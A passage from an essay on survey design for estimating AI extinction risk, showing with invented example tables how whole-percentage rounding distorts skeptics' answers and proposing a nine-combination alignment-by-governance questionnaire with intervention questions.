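Skeptics' risk estimates are often so small that rounding matters more than what they believe. The next table shows three imaginary skeptics using a form that accepts only whole percentages. The risks are listed first for alignment and governance both being inadequate, then for only governance being adequate, only alignment being adequate, and both being adequate.

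| What she believes (invented) | True contrast | What the form records | Recorded contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.025% | +0.225 points | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 |
| 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.2% | 0 | 1%, 0%, 0%, 0% | +1 point |
| 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.6%, 0.4% | 0 | 1%, 1%, 1%, 0% | −1 point |

The form erases an interaction in the top row and creates one in each of the others.

Extra decimal places help only if people use them to express real differences. Good Judgment's original data recorded one superforecaster's answer to several questions about Carlsmith's premises as ".01%". After reading the accompanying review, Carlsmith decided that the text supported different entries, such as "no answer", "less than .5%" and "<.5% or 5%". The same figure had apparently been used for very different answers, so ratios calculated from such entries would reflect how someone had filled in the spreadsheet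 rather than what the forecaster believed.

A skeptic could instead write "1 in 250" or "1 in 4,000", or say how many times as likely catastrophe becomes when governance fails. Ratios like these are easier to compare than 0.4% and 0.025%, but they still need an explanation, because someone may write "1 in a million" just to mean "no".

### A survey that could tell the rules apart

A better survey would use three levels each of alignment and governance, because two levels can't reveal a threshold. The alignment levels could be that the most capable systems often seek power against human wishes, do so occasionally in ways that developers usually catch, or reliably do what developers intend. The governance levels could be that companies face no effective limits, one major country enforces safety rules at home, or all major AI powers enforce them together. The survey should specify in every description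 that highly capable AI exists, since a forecaster who reads "no aligned AI" may picture a world without highly capable AI.

The descriptions should be about equally long and use words instead of scores. *Unpacking cognitive processes in additive and non-additive multiple-cue tasks* (Collsi, Juslin and colleagues) found in two experiments that people rely more on adding up pieces of information when they are given as numbers.

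Each respondent would estimate the probability of each of the nine combinations and the risk of extinction or collapse within it. The combinations should appear in random order, because someone who works from the worst combination to the best may just subtract a bit from the risk each time. Half could answer in percentages and half in odds. If the first group tends to subtract equal amounts and the second tends to divide by equal factors, the pattern comes from the answer format and is weak evidence of their beliefs.

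These invented figures show what each rule predicts. Each column covers both orders, so "half, none" means half effort on either factor and none on the other.

| Risk | None, none | Half, none | Full, none | Half, half | Full, half | Full, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 40% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Both are needed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Neither is needed | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
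| Threshold | 40% | 35% | 30% | 30% | 25% | 20% |

The most informative combination is half effort on both. If either factor is enough, only the stronger one counts, so half effort on both is no better than half effort on one. If both are needed, only the weaker one counts, so raising just one from half to full gains nothing. Under the threshold rule, half effort on both is worth as much as full effort on one if the steps are equal in size, so respondents should say how much a step in governance is worth relative to one in alignment. If neither is needed, even failure on both carries only a tiny risk.

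The survey would also include four separate questions about intervention, one for each corner combination. Respondents would suppose that a campaign unconnected with any accident had set the level of governance, and that a research programme chosen by lottery had set the level of alignment. If their answers match the earlier ones, a funder can use the table directly. Otherwise, the funder should use the intervention answers, because the four rules are claims about the effects of alignment and governance. With these questions, the survey needs 22 estimates from each person, fewer than the 32 that McCaslin and colleagues asked for.

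Respondents should also explain their estimates for the two extreme cases, where alignment and governance both succeed or both fail. If a skeptic's estimate for the second case is low on the grounds that governments would surely step in, she has ignored the condition that governance has failed, and researchers should ask her again. Researchers should also publish each respondent's table and reasons.

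McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that all of their participants were either concerned experts or skeptical superforecasters, so they couldn't separate the effects of worry from those of training or forecasting skill. A new survey would also need skeptical experts and concerned superforecasters. Many of the earlier forecasts were made very quickly, and respondents to a new survey should have more than a few minutes to consider each of the nine unfamiliar futures.

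Researchers can check whether respondents revise their estimates as they said they would, even though nobody can yet check the final estimates against what happens by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this when their questions start to resolve in 2030. For example, a respondent who said that an enforced treaty would halve her estimate could answer again if governments ever sign one.
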